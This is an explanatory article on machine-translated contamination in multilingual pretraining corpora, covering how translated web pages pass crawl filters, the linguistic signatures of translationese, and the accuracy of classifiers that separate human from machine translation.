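# Detecting machine-translated text in multilingual pretraining corpora

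## What machine-translated contamination is and how it enters training data

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Developers take most of that text from the public web. English text is plentiful there, but in languages with little online writing, part of what developers collect is the output of translation software, which website owners have published, usually without saying so. Machine-translated contamination is unlabeled machine-translated text in a training corpus. A model that learns Swahili from such a corpus learns it partly from the output of an older program, and its developers have no record of which pages were machine-translated.

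*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a corpus of about 4.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) in 36 languages, all machine-translated from a 100-billion-token sample of English web data. Because it is labeled as machine translation, anyone building a training set can leave it out, give it less weight or compare it with other text. They can't do this with translated pages that have entered a corpus unnoticed.

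Researchers more often use "contamination" to mean the leaking of test questions into training data, which lets a model score well on a benchmark from memory. Test questions can also leak in translation. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes deliberately training two multilingual models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, on benchmark test sets, in English and in translation. Leaked questions make benchmark scores unreliable, while machine-translated contamination affects what a model learns about a language, and a corpus can have either problem without the other.

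### Four kinds of text

Native text is text that a person originally wrote in a given language. Human translation (HT) is translation by a person who didn't start from machine output. Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, and post-edited translation is machine output that a person has corrected. Translations of every kind tend to differ measurably from native text, for example in vocabulary and sentence structure. Linguists call these differences translationese.

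Post-editing blurs the boundary between human and machine translation. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested detectors on English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, and they concede that they cannot rule out post-edited text among their human translations. Earlier research had found that post-edited text can be closer to machine translation than to unaided human translation. This mixing is part of the ordinary workflow on Wikipedia, where the editing tool introduced in *Content Translation* (2015) supplies machine translation for some language pairs and editors revise it as much or as little as they like.

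Yemanberhan and her colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same source sentences, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the subject matter. But a web corpus also contains text originally written in the language, such as blog posts, and a detector that can distinguish the two kinds of translation may still mislabel this native text as machine-translated.

### From crawl to corpus

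Most corpus builders start from Common Crawl, a project that scrapes web pages and shares the archive for free. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 of its snapshots, from summer 2013 to April 2024, into 5 billion documents covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) combined 7.2 petabytes of Common Crawl and Internet Archive crawls to produce about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Translated pages may be more likely to be crawled in the first place. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) point out that Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and that pages often link to their own versions in other languages.

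Both pipelines then extract the text with a program called Trafilatura, which removes a page's code and keeps the running text. This also removes any traces that a translation plug-in left in the code.

A language identifier then assigns each document a language and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues set the minimum score separately for each language, at one standard deviation below the median, and never under 0.3 or over 0.9:

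threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}}

For Swahili, the best threshold in their experiments was about 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the data. The score measures how much a text looks like Swahili, so garbled output full of untranslated words may fall below the threshold, but fluent machine-translated text will pass.

When a small language has a large relative, the language identifier's mistakes can fill more than 90% of the small language's corpus with text in the large one. Penedo and colleagues also call this contamination, though native speakers may have written the misidentified text. To filter it out, they required documents to contain words that are common in the target language and rare elsewhere, but competent machine translation also passes this test. They kept documents that failed the test if the web address contained the language's code or name. Sites that publish automatic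 translations often put the language code in the address, so this exception may readmit some machine-translated pages.

Deduplication removes near-copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, calls a technique named MinHash the standard approach at scale. MinHash reduces each page to a set of numerical fingerprints, built so that the chance of two pages agreeing on any one fingerprint equals *s*, the share of their word sequences that they have in common. FineWeb2 uses sequences of five words and fourteen groups of eight fingerprints, and treats two pages as copies if they agree on all eight in at least one group. The probability of a match is therefore

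1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

That comes to about 92% when *s* is 0.8 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. A page and its translation share almost no five-word sequences, and the pipeline only compares pages in the same language. Even two translations of the same article into the same language by different programs will usually differ enough in wording for the pipeline to keep both.

Quality filters come last, and they mostly rely on counts. FineWeb2 requires each document to contain at least two very common words of the language, and it discards documents with too much repetition, odd word lengths or too few lines that end in punctuation. Even moderately good machine translation passes all these checks. FineWeb2 also derives some thresholds from the statistics of each language's Wikipedia, and *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) notes that some smaller editions contain machine-translated text. The thresholds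 for those languages may therefore be based partly on the kind of text that should be removed.

None of these steps tests whether a person or a program produced the text. The HPLT team adds quality scores and, for 104 languages, register labels, which are automatic tags for the type of web text, such as a news report or a blog. Its human checkers reviewed samples in 23 languages and marked "very obvious machine translation" as unnatural text, a category that by definition excludes MT that reads well.

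### Low-resource languages and layers of old output

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow, Bawden and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a continuum on which any cut-off is arbitrary. It counts nearly 280 million publicly available translated sentence pairs for English and French, around 700,000 for English and Myanmar, and 35,000 for English and Fon, a West African language with about 2 million speakers. Contamination is a greater problem for low-resource languages because they have little native text to dilute the translated pages, and because translation programs have had few examples to learn from, which makes those pages worse.

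Machine-translated contamination may not reach very small languages. Thompson and colleagues do not expect their findings on low-resource languages to extend to those that no MT system supports, since nobody can fill the web with machine translations into them. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*), out of the more than 7,000 that people speak. The languages most likely to be contaminated are those that MT systems support but in which few people write online.

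Paying customers could get machine translation over a network by 1988. *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation* (Gaspari and Hutchins, 2007) dates the first free service open to any internet user to 9 December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista and the translation company Systran launched Babel Fish, with ten language combinations among major European languages. By 2007 there were over 30 free services. Raw and corrected output were both in circulation even before Babel Fish. On the subscription network CompuServe, where post-editing cost ten times as much, 85% of requests were for unedited text, but post-edited jobs were longer, so the unedited share was closer to 60% by word count.

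Early commercial systems were mostly rule-based, with vocabularies and grammars that linguists wrote by hand. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, announced a Google service for Arabic and English that estimated which translations were probable from billions of words of text, including human translations aligned with their originals. In 2016 Google moved to neural translation, in which a neural network learns to translate whole sentences. More recently, machine translations have also come from general language models, which learn from web text at large and can do many things besides translate. In December 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*, Google brought its Gemini model into Translate.

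Output from all these periods remains online. Thompson and colleagues infer that much of the MT on the web is probably very low quality by modern standards, because sites added it over many years with whatever system they had. The date of a crawl only limits how recent the translation system could be. Any Google translation in a 2013 snapshot predates the company's neural system, but a machine-translated page in a 2024 snapshot could have been translated in any year since the 1990s.

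### How to score a text and how to score a detector

A detector is any method that decides or scores whether a text is machine-translated. Some detectors start from perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* words in which the model gave the *i*-th word the probability *pᵢ*, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. If the model gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. At one in a hundred, it is 100.

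Quality estimation scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. For example, a quality-estimation model should give "buenas noches" a low score as a translation of "good morning", even without being given the correct "buenos días". Thompson and colleagues used CometQE for this. The related metric COMET, as Yemanberhan and colleagues applied it, also requires a human reference translation, which the web seldom provides. Neither score shows whether a person or a program produced the translation, since a careless person can score below a good program.

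A third method is to train a classifier. An encoder is a model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its content and form, and fine-tuning means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. Yemanberhan and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, on 110,000 English and Spanish sentences labelled HT or MT. The fine-tuned models label a Spanish sentence as HT or MT.

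A detector's MT recall is the share of machine-translated texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of each class that it identifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. When the same researchers asked the language model Claude Opus 4, without giving it examples, to judge whether English sentences from European Union legislation were machine-translated, its MT recall was 0.23. It recognised 0.74 of the human translations, which makes the false-positive rate 0.26 and the balanced accuracy 0.485, so it flagged human translations slightly more often than machine translations. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the test had seven machine translations for every human one, and a program that always answered "machine" would have been right 87.5% of the time.

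Results also depend on whether the detector was trained on output from the same translation systems. Systems whose output was in the training data are called seen translators, and all others are unseen translators. The four systems that supplied the training examples in this study all date from 2022 or later, so for a detector of this kind, older machine-translated text on the web comes from unseen translators.

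### The feedback loop

The larger worry is that contamination reinforces itself, as each generation of models learns from the translations of the one before. Thompson and colleagues observe that researchers began scraping the web for translation training data around the time free online MT appeared, so the conditions for this cycle have existed for almost thirty years. The cycle has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

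1. *Someone publishes MT output.* Schwartz, in *Reddit uses AI to translate millions of pages and Google's OK with it*, reports that the discussion site Reddit translates its pages automatically on that scale, and that Google has dropped its advice to site owners to block automatically translated pages from crawlers. Much MT never gets this far. People translate about a trillion words a month with Google's tools, by Yao's count, and most read the result and move on. When Google translates a search result for a reader, it hosts no translated page for a crawler to find.

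2. *The output enters a training corpus.* The filters described above do little to prevent it, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that MT makes up a large fraction of all web content in lower-resource languages.

3. *It changes the model.* Presence in a corpus does not establish this. The effect could be harmful, negligible or even useful, and the makers of MultiSynt/MT translated trillions of tokens in the expectation that it would be useful. Only training runs that vary the amount or kind of translated text can settle the matter.

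4. *That model's output returns to the web.* This has become easier to imagine now that Google builds its text translation on Gemini, since one pretrained model can both learn from web text and supply translations to people who publish them. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) raises a related route, in which an article that a model wrote in one language spreads to others through translation.

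A crawl can contain a lot of machine-translated text without measurably harming the models trained on it. Theories of "model collapse" predict that damage accumulates over generations when models train repeatedly on model output, but harm in a single training run would not show this.

Corpus builders more immediately want to know whether a detector can remove machine-translated text and whether it can measure how much there is. Removal depends on classifying individual documents correctly, because every false positive deletes a page that a person wrote, and a language with a few thousand such pages cannot spare many. Measurement can tolerate more errors, because a builder who knows how often a detector errs in each direction can correct the total without knowing which documents it misclassified. But those error rates come from test sets, and the correction works only if they also hold on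 the web, which contains thirty years of output from translation systems that may be missing from the detector's training data.

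## Linguistic signatures: comparing translated with native text

Linguists compared translations with native text long before language models were trained on web pages. Gellerstam (1986) named the phenomenon "translationese" in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*. He compared Swedish originals with Swedish translations from English and treated the differences as statistical rather than as signs of poor translation.

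One odd phrase does not prove that a page was translated, since native authors may use it too. The evidence is how often a pattern occurs across a lot of text. Crawled pages seldom come with their source text, so the most useful patterns for finding contamination are those that a program can count in the translation alone.

### Four regularities and how to count them

Translation scholars expect translated text to be simpler than native text, more explicit and more conventional, and to carry traces of the source language.

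Simplification means a smaller vocabulary and plainer sentences. The usual measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the number of all words (tokens). The sentence "The old house was big, the garden was huge and the view was vast" has 14 tokens and 10 types, so its ratio is 10/14, or 0.71. A translator who uses the same adjective every time might write "The old house was big, the garden was big and the view was big", which also has 14 tokens but only 8 types, so its ratio is 0.57.

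The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words repeat. If the first sentence is followed by "The garden was old and the house was vast", all nine added words are repeats and the ratio falls to 10/23, or 0.43, although the vocabulary is no poorer. The ratio is therefore only useful for comparing texts of similar length. Two other measures of simplification are average sentence length and lexical density, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

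Explicitation means spelling out what the source left implicit. A translator may write "the minister" where the source has "he", or add "therefore" where the source has no linking word. Researchers measure it by counting pronouns and linking words.

Conventional style, also called normalisation or standardisation, means preferring the most usual way of saying something. Machine translation should be especially prone to it, since a system that picks the most probable wording will keep picking the same one. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) cites a study of Wikipedia texts in which English-to-Italian systems used only the most frequent of the possible translations.

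Interference is the effect of the source language. Italian lets speakers leave out subject pronouns, for instance, and Italian translations contain more of them than native Italian does, probably because many source languages require them. To measure interference in word order, researchers replace every word with its part of speech, so that "the minister answered quickly" becomes "article noun verb adverb", and then count the sequences. Toral goes further and trains one language model on such sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language. He scores each translation with both and subtracts:

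difference = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

Suppose a German translation of an English text has a perplexity of 9 under the English model and 7 under the German one, a difference of 2. A more literal translation of the same text might score 8 and 7.5, a difference of only 0.5, which means its grammar is closer to English. To use this measure on a crawled page, a corpus builder would have to guess the source language.

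### From counts to classifiers

Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, first showed that a program could use such counts to recognise translations with high accuracy. They trained support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two classes, on Italian articles about geopolitics. A combination of these classifiers was right 86.7% of the time. It found 83.3% of the translated articles, and 89.3% of the articles it flagged were translations. Ten people, five of them professional translators, did much worse on average, and this may be because people look for the wrong things. In an experiment by Tirkkonen-Condit, in *Translationese*, readers could not readily identify translations. They relied on whether a text contained many expressions peculiar to the target language, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them.

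Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, tested whether translations from different languages have the same signature. They mainly used Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches and their translations. They compared original English with English translated from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish, in chunks of almost 2,000 words. The only features were the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "also", which do grammatical work and depend little on the subject.

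With all five source languages mixed in both training and test data, the classifier separated translations from originals with 96.7% accuracy. "Therefore" was almost twice as frequent in the translations, "furthermore" four times as frequent, and "he" less than half as frequent, much as explicitation predicts. But when Koppel and Ordan trained on translations from one language and tested on translations from another, accuracy depended on how closely the two languages were related. Among French, Italian and Spanish, it stayed between 84.5% and 91.5%. When one of the two languages was Finnish, it was mostly around 60%, not far above chance. For example, "me" was five times rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English but more frequent in translations from German, so a classifier trained on translations from Finnish learned a rule that was wrong for German.

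Some of the signature carried over between languages. Koppel and Ordan picked the twenty function words that best separated originals from translations in general, and a classifier using only these words was more than 80% accurate even between Finnish and the other languages.

Volansky (2012), in *On the Features of Translationese*, turned the question round and used classifiers to test the scholars' hypotheses, one feature set at a time. Her thesis covers 32 features of English translated from ten languages. Some separated translations from originals very well and others no better than chance. Average sentence length, a supposed sign of simplification, varied so much with the source language that she doubted the "universals" of translation were universal. Volansky published the work in 2015 with her supervisors, Noam Ordan and Shuly Wintner. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An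 Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, list the accuracies that the 2015 article gives for the features they adopted:

| Feature | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | 72% |
| Frequency of each pronoun | 77% |
| Frequency of punctuation marks | 81% |
| Single parts of speech | 90% |
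| Frequency of each function word | 96% |
| Sequences of two parts of speech | 97% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Three-word sequences with at least two function words, any other word replaced by its part of speech | 100% |

Measures that reduce a text to one number do poorly, including the best known, the type-token ratio. The best features consist of many separate frequencies, but these also give a classifier more chances to pick up peculiarities of the corpus unrelated to translation. The ranking does not hold for every language. Vocabulary richness was the most informative simplification measure for Spanish technical texts in Ilisei (2010), which reached up to 97.62% accuracy.

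### What machine translation adds

A translation system could have its own signature on top of that of translation in general. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, looked for it in vocabulary. They trained three kinds of system on almost 1.5 million pairs of Europarl sentences, from English into French and into Spanish: a statistical system and two neural ones, an older recurrent network and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They then compared the output with the human translations of the same text. In the Spanish test set, human translators used 7.6 different words per thousand, the statistical system 5.9, the Transformer 3.0 and the recurrent network 2.6. (All these ratios are tiny because the test sets run to millions of words.)

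They also used a measure that depends less on text length, the average length of text over which the type-token ratio stays above a fixed value. The human Spanish scored 97.1, the Transformer 94.5, the statistical system 92.6 and the recurrent network 85.5. The Transformer's vocabulary was therefore 60% poorer than the human translators' over the whole collection, but only about 3% poorer over a short stretch. It had lost rare words, which a reader or a detector would hardly notice on one page. The collection-wide loss may also be larger than in published machine translation, because these neural systems worked with whole words, while most neural systems build words from smaller pieces.

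Vanmassenhove and colleagues also trained systems on machine-translated English paired with the original human-written French or Spanish. This did not consistently reduce the richness of the output. The Transformer's Spanish output had a slightly higher type-token ratio but a lower score on the length-resistant measure. Only the input side of the training data was machine-made, so the experiment does not test a feedback loop, in which a model also learns to write from machine output.

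Toral compared human, post-edited and raw machine translations to see what remains of the signature after a person corrects the machine's output. In all six sets of texts, which covered news and subtitles, the type-token ratio was highest in human translation, lower in post-edited text and lowest in raw output. In the English-to-German subtitles, the ratio was 3.9% lower for post-edited text and 10.9% lower for raw output than for human translation. Overall, he concluded that post-edited text is simpler and more conventional than human translation and closer to the source language.

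The evidence for this has some weak points. Volunteers produced the human subtitle translations, while professionals did the post-editing. In one of the two news collections, the human translators had worked from Czech and the machines from other languages. An earlier study, which Toral cites, found that neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell post-edited text from human translation. Collections can differ slightly on average even when individual texts can't be told apart, so a vocabulary measure could suggest that a Wikipedia edition contains post-edited text without identifying which articles.

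The type of translation system also matters. In Toral's data, rule-based and neural systems had lower type-token ratios than statistical ones, even after post-editing. By that measure, machine-translated web pages from the years when statistical systems dominated would be the hardest to tell from human translation, even though their grammar was often worse than that of neural output.

### Topic, genre and single systems

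A classifier that separates translated from native text may be relying on differences unrelated to translation. Volansky gives the example of the word "Paris", which is more common in translations from French than in original English. It would help a program sort the texts, but it is not a sign of translation itself. She describes how Marius Popescu (2011) classified mostly nineteenth-century books by their five-character sequences. Accuracy was at least 99.5% when the training and test books came from the same mix. When he trained on British books and translations from French, then tested on American books and translations from German, accuracy fell to 45.8%, below chance. It rose to 77.1% after he used the French originals to remove proper names. Much of the near-perfect score must have come from names and the makeup of the collection.

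Topic can confound the comparison of translated with native text. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) examine this problem in a paper named after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Valentini and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for avoiding features that reflect meaning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite it for the same point about topic in *Translationese-index*, along with work by Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2022). The risk is greatest for neural classifiers, which take the words themselves as input. Using function words and parts of speech as features reduces the risk somewhat, but does not protect against differences of genre.

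*Linguistic Features of Genre and Method Variation in Translation* (Lapshinova-Koltunski and Zampieri, 2017) examined German translations of English texts in seven genres, produced by people and by rule-based and statistical systems. A classifier using sequences of three parts of speech separated human from machine translation with 62.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The same features separated tourist leaflets from fiction with 84% accuracy, and nearly every other pair of genres with more than 65%. In this material, grammar was generally a better guide to genre than to whether a person or a machine had translated the text. If a detector's machine-translated examples are mostly product pages and its human examples mostly novels, it can score well by recognising product pages.

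One of the most conspicuous machine markers that Lapshinova-Koltunski and Zampieri found was the German conjunction "so dass" ("so that"), which occurred 108 times in the machine translations and 6 times in the human ones. All 108 came from a single statistical system, so a detector trained on that system would learn a marker that was absent from the other systems' output. Lapshinova-Koltunski and Zampieri also argue that when Volansky and colleagues separated human from machine translation perfectly, the classifier was probably telling apart the source texts, which differed between the two kinds of translation.

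A classifier's accuracy falls sharply when the genre and the source languages both change. Koppel and Ordan also used a corpus of newspaper text, made up of English originals and translations from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. A classifier trained on Europarl was 64.8% accurate on the newspapers, and one trained on the newspapers was 58.8% accurate on Europarl. When they trained and tested on a mixture of the two corpora, accuracy rose to 90.5%. A detector for the web therefore needs training text as varied as the web, although the mixed test included only genres and source languages that were also in the training data.

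Shorter passages and unfamiliar books also make the task harder. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) trained a classifier on parts of speech to separate paragraphs of English novels from translated ones, and tested it only on books it had not seen. It was 76% accurate, compared with the 98% that Volansky and her co-authors reached using sequences of three parts of speech. It classified 27.5% of the human translations as original English, compared with 21.4% of those from Google Translate and 15.3% of those from TranslateGemma, a translation model built on a general language model. The newer system's output was the easiest to recognise as translation. This may be partly because the original novels date from 1800 to 1930 and the machine translations are modern.

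Even without any confound, a real difference can be too small to be useful. Liu and colleagues had two language models translate English into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. The type-token ratio was 0.734 in the literal versions and 0.739 in the idiomatic ones. That difference is highly significant over thousands of texts (p < 0.00001) but too small to classify a single text. A support vector machine using a set of linguistic features separated the two kinds with only 64% to 74% accuracy.

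### Classifiers that have never seen machine translation

Valentini and colleagues trained a support vector machine for each of five languages on native text and human translation only, so that the classifiers could not learn the quirks of individual machine translation systems. If such a classifier flags machine translation, it must be responding to something that human and machine translation have in common. For German, Spanish, Greek and English, they cut Europarl into chunks of about 2,000 tokens. For Pashto, which has very little digital text, they used ten-sentence passages, with native text from the Pashto Wikipedia and translations from a set of human-translated English Wikipedia articles.

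On human-written test data, the four Europarl classifiers were more than 99% accurate. They also flagged nearly all translations by two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. These were translations of native English text or, for the English classifier, of text in other languages. The English classifier flagged 90% of the translations by Google Translate.

These figures depend on Europarl's records of who spoke in which language. Europarl would label a speech given in English as original English even if the speaker was not a native speaker. Valentini and colleagues therefore repeated the work for three languages on Europarl-UdS, a version that keeps only speeches by confirmed native speakers. The table shows the share of each model's translations that the classifier flagged as translated, for both versions of the corpus.

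| Language and corpus | Accuracy on native text and human translation | Gemini translations flagged | Llama translations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Europarl | 99.79% | 100% | 100% |
| German, Europarl-UdS | 96.66% | 76.0% | 60.6% |
| Spanish, Europarl | 99.81% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Spanish, Europarl-UdS | 88.52% | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Greek, Europarl | 99.95% | 100% | 92.2% |
| English, Europarl | 99.36% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
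| Pashto, Wikipedia | 87.50% | 83.0% | 78.0% |

In Spanish, the error rate rose from about 0.2% to 11.5%. The stricter German and Spanish sets were also less than half the size, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy. But the English training set stayed the same size, and English accuracy still fell to 94.16%. So some of the near-perfect scores on Europarl reflected quirks of the corpus.

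In the German row for Europarl-UdS, the classifier's accuracy is 96.66%. Because the test had equal numbers of native and translated texts, the classifier must have caught at least 93% of the human translations. Yet it caught only 76.0% of Gemini's translations and 60.6% of Llama's. A test on human translation can therefore overstate MT recall by a wide margin, and low-resource languages often have no other test set.

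The Pashto result, 25 mistakes in 200 test passages, is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The passages were shorter, the training set had only 400 texts of each kind, and the native and translated texts were about different subjects. Valentini and colleagues also concede that some of their "native" Wikipedia articles may be translations, a known risk in small editions. If so, the classifier learned from some wrong labels, and some of its apparent mistakes may have been correct. Building such a detector for a low-resource language requires text that is certainly native, but the obvious sources may also contain translations.

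### Text that nobody translated

Valentini and colleagues then had the two models write text directly in each language, for example by continuing a parliamentary speech from its first sentence. The German classifier flagged 60.2% of Gemini's German as translated and 37.6% of Llama's, although neither model had translated anything. In Spanish the shares were 56.6% and 34.7%. The classifier trained on Europarl-UdS found little or no translationese in English text, while its German counterpart flagged 18 to 26 percentage points more, so the effect is not just a general feature of model-written text. Both models are now old, and the shares may differ for newer ones.

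Individual words suggest what the classifier was responding to. The strongest single sign of native German was the common word "auch" ("also"), while "äußerst" ("extremely") was a sign of translation. The models avoided "äußerst", as native authors do, but used "auch" at rates closer to those in translations. People notice odd words more easily than slightly wrong frequencies. A native speaker who judged a sample of single sentences marked none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. The sample was small, the annotators were members of the research team, and a single sentence provides far less evidence than a 2,000-token chunk, so the contrast with 60.2% shows little about whether the annotator or the classifier was right.

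The effect may arise because models process German partly through English-like internal representations, as other research suggests, or because they learned from large amounts of translated German and reproduce its frequencies. If the second explanation holds, model-written text can add translationese to the web even when nobody uses a translation system, which would add a route to the feedback loop. Models wrote less translation-like text in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, and Valentini and colleagues suggest this may be because less translated text in those languages was available for training. That would fit the second explanation, but their other proposals, such as freer word order in Greek and Pashto, also fit the pattern. Settling the question requires models whose training data is known.

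Suppose a German crawl contains 1,000 documents: 600 written by people as native text, 100 translated by people, 150 translated by machines and 150 written directly by a model like Gemini. At the rates Valentini and colleagues found on Europarl, the classifier would flag about one native document, all the human and machine translations, and about 90 of the model-written documents. Of these 341 flagged documents, 150, or 44%, would be machine translations. A corpus builder who counted every flagged document as a machine translation would estimate the machine-translated share of the crawl at 34%, when it is really 15%. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how much of the crawl is human translation and how much is model-written, which the classifier cannot distinguish.

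This problem mainly affects recent crawls. Hardly any web text from 2013 came from a language model that could write fluent German, so a translationese score on a snapshot from that year picks up only human and machine translation, without separating them. On a 2026 snapshot, the same score also picks up text that models wrote without translating.

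## Classifier tests on known human and machine translations

A classifier that detects translationese flags human and machine translations alike. To separate the two, researchers take source sentences that already have human translations, run them through one or more translation systems, and label each translation as human or machine. They train a classifier on part of this collection and test it on the rest. The classifier receives only the translation, and because both classes come from the same source sentences, it cannot separate them by subject.

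Public collections of human translations are risky test material because developers may have trained their translation systems on them, which would make the output more like the human version than it would be on new text. To avoid this, van der Werff, van Noord and Toral (2022), in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation*, used news articles that the organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, publish for testing. They tested only on articles first written in German, because about half of the German texts in their collection had been translated from English, so the English versions were original text and not human translations.

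No classifier can be perfect, because people and programs sometimes write the same sentence. If a share *d* of the machine translations match the human ones word for word, the classifier has to give both copies the same label and gets one of them wrong. With equal numbers of human and machine translations, then,

maximum accuracy = 1 − *d*/2

DeepL, a commercial translation service, matched the human translator in 3.9% of the sentences tested by van der Werff and co-authors. A classifier can only guess on those sentences, so its maximum accuracy is 98%. The maximum is lower for predictable text. In the Canadian parliamentary proceedings tested in *Human or Neural Translation?* (Bhardwaj, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2020), Google Translate matched the human version in 15.5% of sentences, for a maximum of 92%.

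### From broken phrases to fluent output

Early work in this line involved no machine translation. Kurokawa, Goutte and Isabelle (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Translated Text and its Impact on Machine Translation*, separated native text from human translation in the same Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which record the language each member spoke. Their support vector machine, which used counts of neighbouring word pairs, was about 90% accurate on blocks of consecutive sentences but only 77% on single sentences. Some of the strongest clues were the names of political parties, since French-speaking and English-speaking members tend to belong to different parties. Replacing content words with parts of speech lowered accuracy to about 85% on blocks and just under 70% on sentences.

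Arase and Zhou (2013), in *Machine Translation Detection from Monolingual Web-Text*, looked for "phrase salad", a typical fault of the statistical systems of the time in which each phrase is correct but the phrases don't fit together. A sentence may contain "not only", for example, without "but also". Arase and Zhou collected Japanese and English versions of pages from eight popular websites, checked that people had written them, and had three statistical systems translate them. They measured how well each sentence fitted language models of human and of machine-translated text, and whether it contained both parts of such split phrases.

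The classifier was 95.8% accurate on Japanese sentences and 93.1% on English ones. Three native Japanese speakers, who judged about 700 sentences between them, were 88.2% accurate. The classifier's accuracy fell to 91.6% on sentences of ten words or fewer, and to 80.6% on the unprocessed text of 69 randomly crawled web pages, which was full of short phrases, script fragments and product codes. Always answering "human" would have scored 58% on those pages.

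Aharoni, Koppel and Goldberg (2014), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Translated Text and Translation Quality Estimation*, found that detection accuracy depends heavily on the translation system. They translated Canadian parliamentary French into English with seven systems and trained a separate classifier for each, using only function words and sequences of parts of speech. Accuracy ranged from 59.5% for Google Translate to 88.9% for a system called Trident, which produced phrases such as "had a direct rope with after 11 septembre". Output was harder to detect when it came from systems with higher BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation, and BLEU accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy between systems.

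Neural translation removed most of the broken phrases. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained classifiers on 530,000 English sentences from a large institutional translation service, each with a human French translation and one from a neural system they had built. The best classifier that used only the French text was 84.3% accurate on new sentences from the same service. The researchers then tested on other material, translated by DeepL and Google Translate. For each set, the most accurate classifier scored as follows:

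| Test text | DeepL | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| News | 77.3% | 71.3% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| European Parliament | 61.5% | 59.8% |
| Canadian parliament | 58.5% | 57.9% |

On web pages, which most resemble a pretraining corpus, accuracy was at least 15 points below the 84.3%. Some of the classifiers' apparent skill also came from trivial features of the text. In 32 cases where the classifiers had labeled both translations correctly, the researchers edited the machine translation by hand until its label changed. In half of these cases, they had to change at most a few words, and sometimes they only had to remove the space in a section number such as "5 c)".

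On single sentences of German news translated into English, van der Werff and colleagues reached 66.1% accuracy with DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, and 54.9% with a support vector machine that used counts of words and word pairs. The word counts show only slight remaining differences between the human and machine translations. DeepL used "almost" and never "nearly", and always wrote "US" where the human translators sometimes wrote "U.S.". It also wrote "programme", but only because the researchers had to choose a variety of English and chose British.

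More recent results are no better. García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2025), in *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, fine-tuned the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa for six language pairs and five translation systems. It was 55% to 68% accurate on single sentences from the translation system it was trained on. They also retrained a method that came first among 125 entries in a 2024 contest for detecting model-written text, and it scored between 49% and 57%. A good detector of AI writing may therefore be useless for detecting machine translation.

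Classifiers are more accurate when they have access to the source sentence. When García-Romero and his co-authors gave a classifier the internal states of a translation model that had processed both the source and the translation, accuracy rose to between 60% and 80%. On the Common Crawl pages used by Bhardwaj and colleagues, adding the source raised accuracy to 83%. But someone filtering a pretraining corpus would have to find the source first to get this improvement.

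### Longer texts and other source languages

A document provides more evidence than a sentence. When van der Werff and colleagues classified whole documents translated by DeepL by a vote over their sentence classifier's labels, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 72.5%. If errors on different sentences were independent and equally common in both classes, a majority vote over 13 sentences, roughly the average document length in the test, would be right 89% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, so either the classifier favored one label or its errors on sentences from the same document tended to occur together.

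Training DeBERTa on documents of up to 512 tokens raised accuracy to 76.8%. With Google Translate's output, the same approach scored 95.9% on the tuning documents but 60.8% on the test documents. The test set had only 145 source documents, and results varied a lot between training runs.

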